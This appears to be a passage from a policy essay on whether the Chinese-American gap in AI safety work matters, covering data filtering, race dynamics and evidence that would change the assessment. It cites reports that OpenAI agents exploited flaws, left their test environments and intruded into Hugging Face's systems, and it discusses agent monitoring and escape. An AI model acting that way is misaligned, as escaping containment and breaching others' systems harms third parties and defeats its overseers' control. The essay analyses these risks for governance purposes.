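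OpenAI also had time to notice the problem. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour first emerged more than two months before the break-in, and that OpenAI concluded its alignment work had failed as much as its security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments.

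OpenAI had published a safety framework in 2023, and FAR.AI later found the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol among the hardest to break. Neither the framework nor the safeguards protected Hugging Face, because a company can train its products to refuse dangerous requests and still fail to control agents on its own network. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If that is true, OpenAI had working guardrails but did not use them where it ran its most dangerous agents.

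The incident weakens the idea that Chinese companies would be safe if they did as much visible safety work as American ones, but it doesn't show that the gap is unimportant. If OpenAI's large safety staff could overlook the warning signs for weeks, a start-up with five or ten people working on alignment could easily do the same.

A less prepared company might also have struggled to match OpenAI's response. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research work on its premises for a total of six days, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt describe in their full report. It also published its plans to tighten network controls and monitor its agents' reasoning. Chinese companies can now take the same precautions without first having an accident themselves.

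### Copying safety methods

If copying published safety methods takes few resources, followers can close much of the gap whenever they want to. Recent work on cyberattacks suggests that this is true of some methods. Moonshot and Tencent reduced their models' hacking skills within months of the first warnings about Mythos. Li Xiaojian of Fangcun AI told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive cyber material from training is "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", though no method can eliminate the risk.

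Moonshot's result shows the limits of filtering dangerous data out of training. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that the model Moonshot trained without dangerous cyber data scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key benchmark. General programming skill may give a model much of what it needs to attack software, even if its developer removes that data. Filtering could work better in biology, where a model needs more specific facts, but nobody can be sure until a company tries it on a frontier model and outsiders retrain that model.

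Controls on a company's own agents are harder to copy. Other companies can read OpenAI's plan, but to follow it they have to rebuild their networks, hire people to investigate alarms and give somebody the authority to stop a training run. These measures also matter most for preventing loss of control.

### Fear of careless rivals

The gap could also raise the risk at American companies. If an American company believes that a careless Chinese rival is close behind, it may decide that continuing is safer than pausing for testing and letting the rival catch up. It could decide this even if it is wrong about the rival, so exaggerated claims about Chinese carelessness can also do damage.

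Zeng Yi gave Chinese officials a version of this warning in September 2026, writing that an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl is only a matter of time if countries continue to "prioritise competition over governance". Better safety work in China might therefore make Chinese systems safer and also give American companies one less reason to hurry. The second effect is probably smaller, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be racing one another.

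### Facts that would change the answer

On current evidence, the gap matters more for misuse than for loss of control, and it matters most for biological weapons, where the evidence is weakest. Several discoveries could change this assessment.

| Question | The gap matters more if | The gap matters less if |
|---|---|---|
| Do open models help novices in a real laboratory? | Novices get much further with them | They get no further than with a search engine |
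| When would another easy source appear? | A year or more after the Chinese model | Within weeks |
| How strong are closed models' safeguards? | Attackers can't break them at a reasonable cost | Attackers break them soon after release |
| Does filtering dangerous training data work? | It works, but Chinese companies don't use it | Attackers can cheaply restore the lost ability |
| How long is the capability lag? | It disappears, or Chinese models take the lead | It grows |
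| How well do Chinese companies control their own agents? | An agent escapes and nobody notices | Monitoring regularly stops attempts |

The failure of filtering is in the "matters less" column because a careful company would then have little advantage over a careless one if both published their weights. But the danger itself would be greater, and keeping weights private would become more important.

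Governments could answer some of these questions fairly cheaply. Remler estimates in Just Security that $60 million a year would pay for a robust testing operation at CAISI, including regular evaluations of Chinese models. A laboratory trial that gave novices a leading Chinese open-weight model would be especially useful, because such studies have concentrated on American models.
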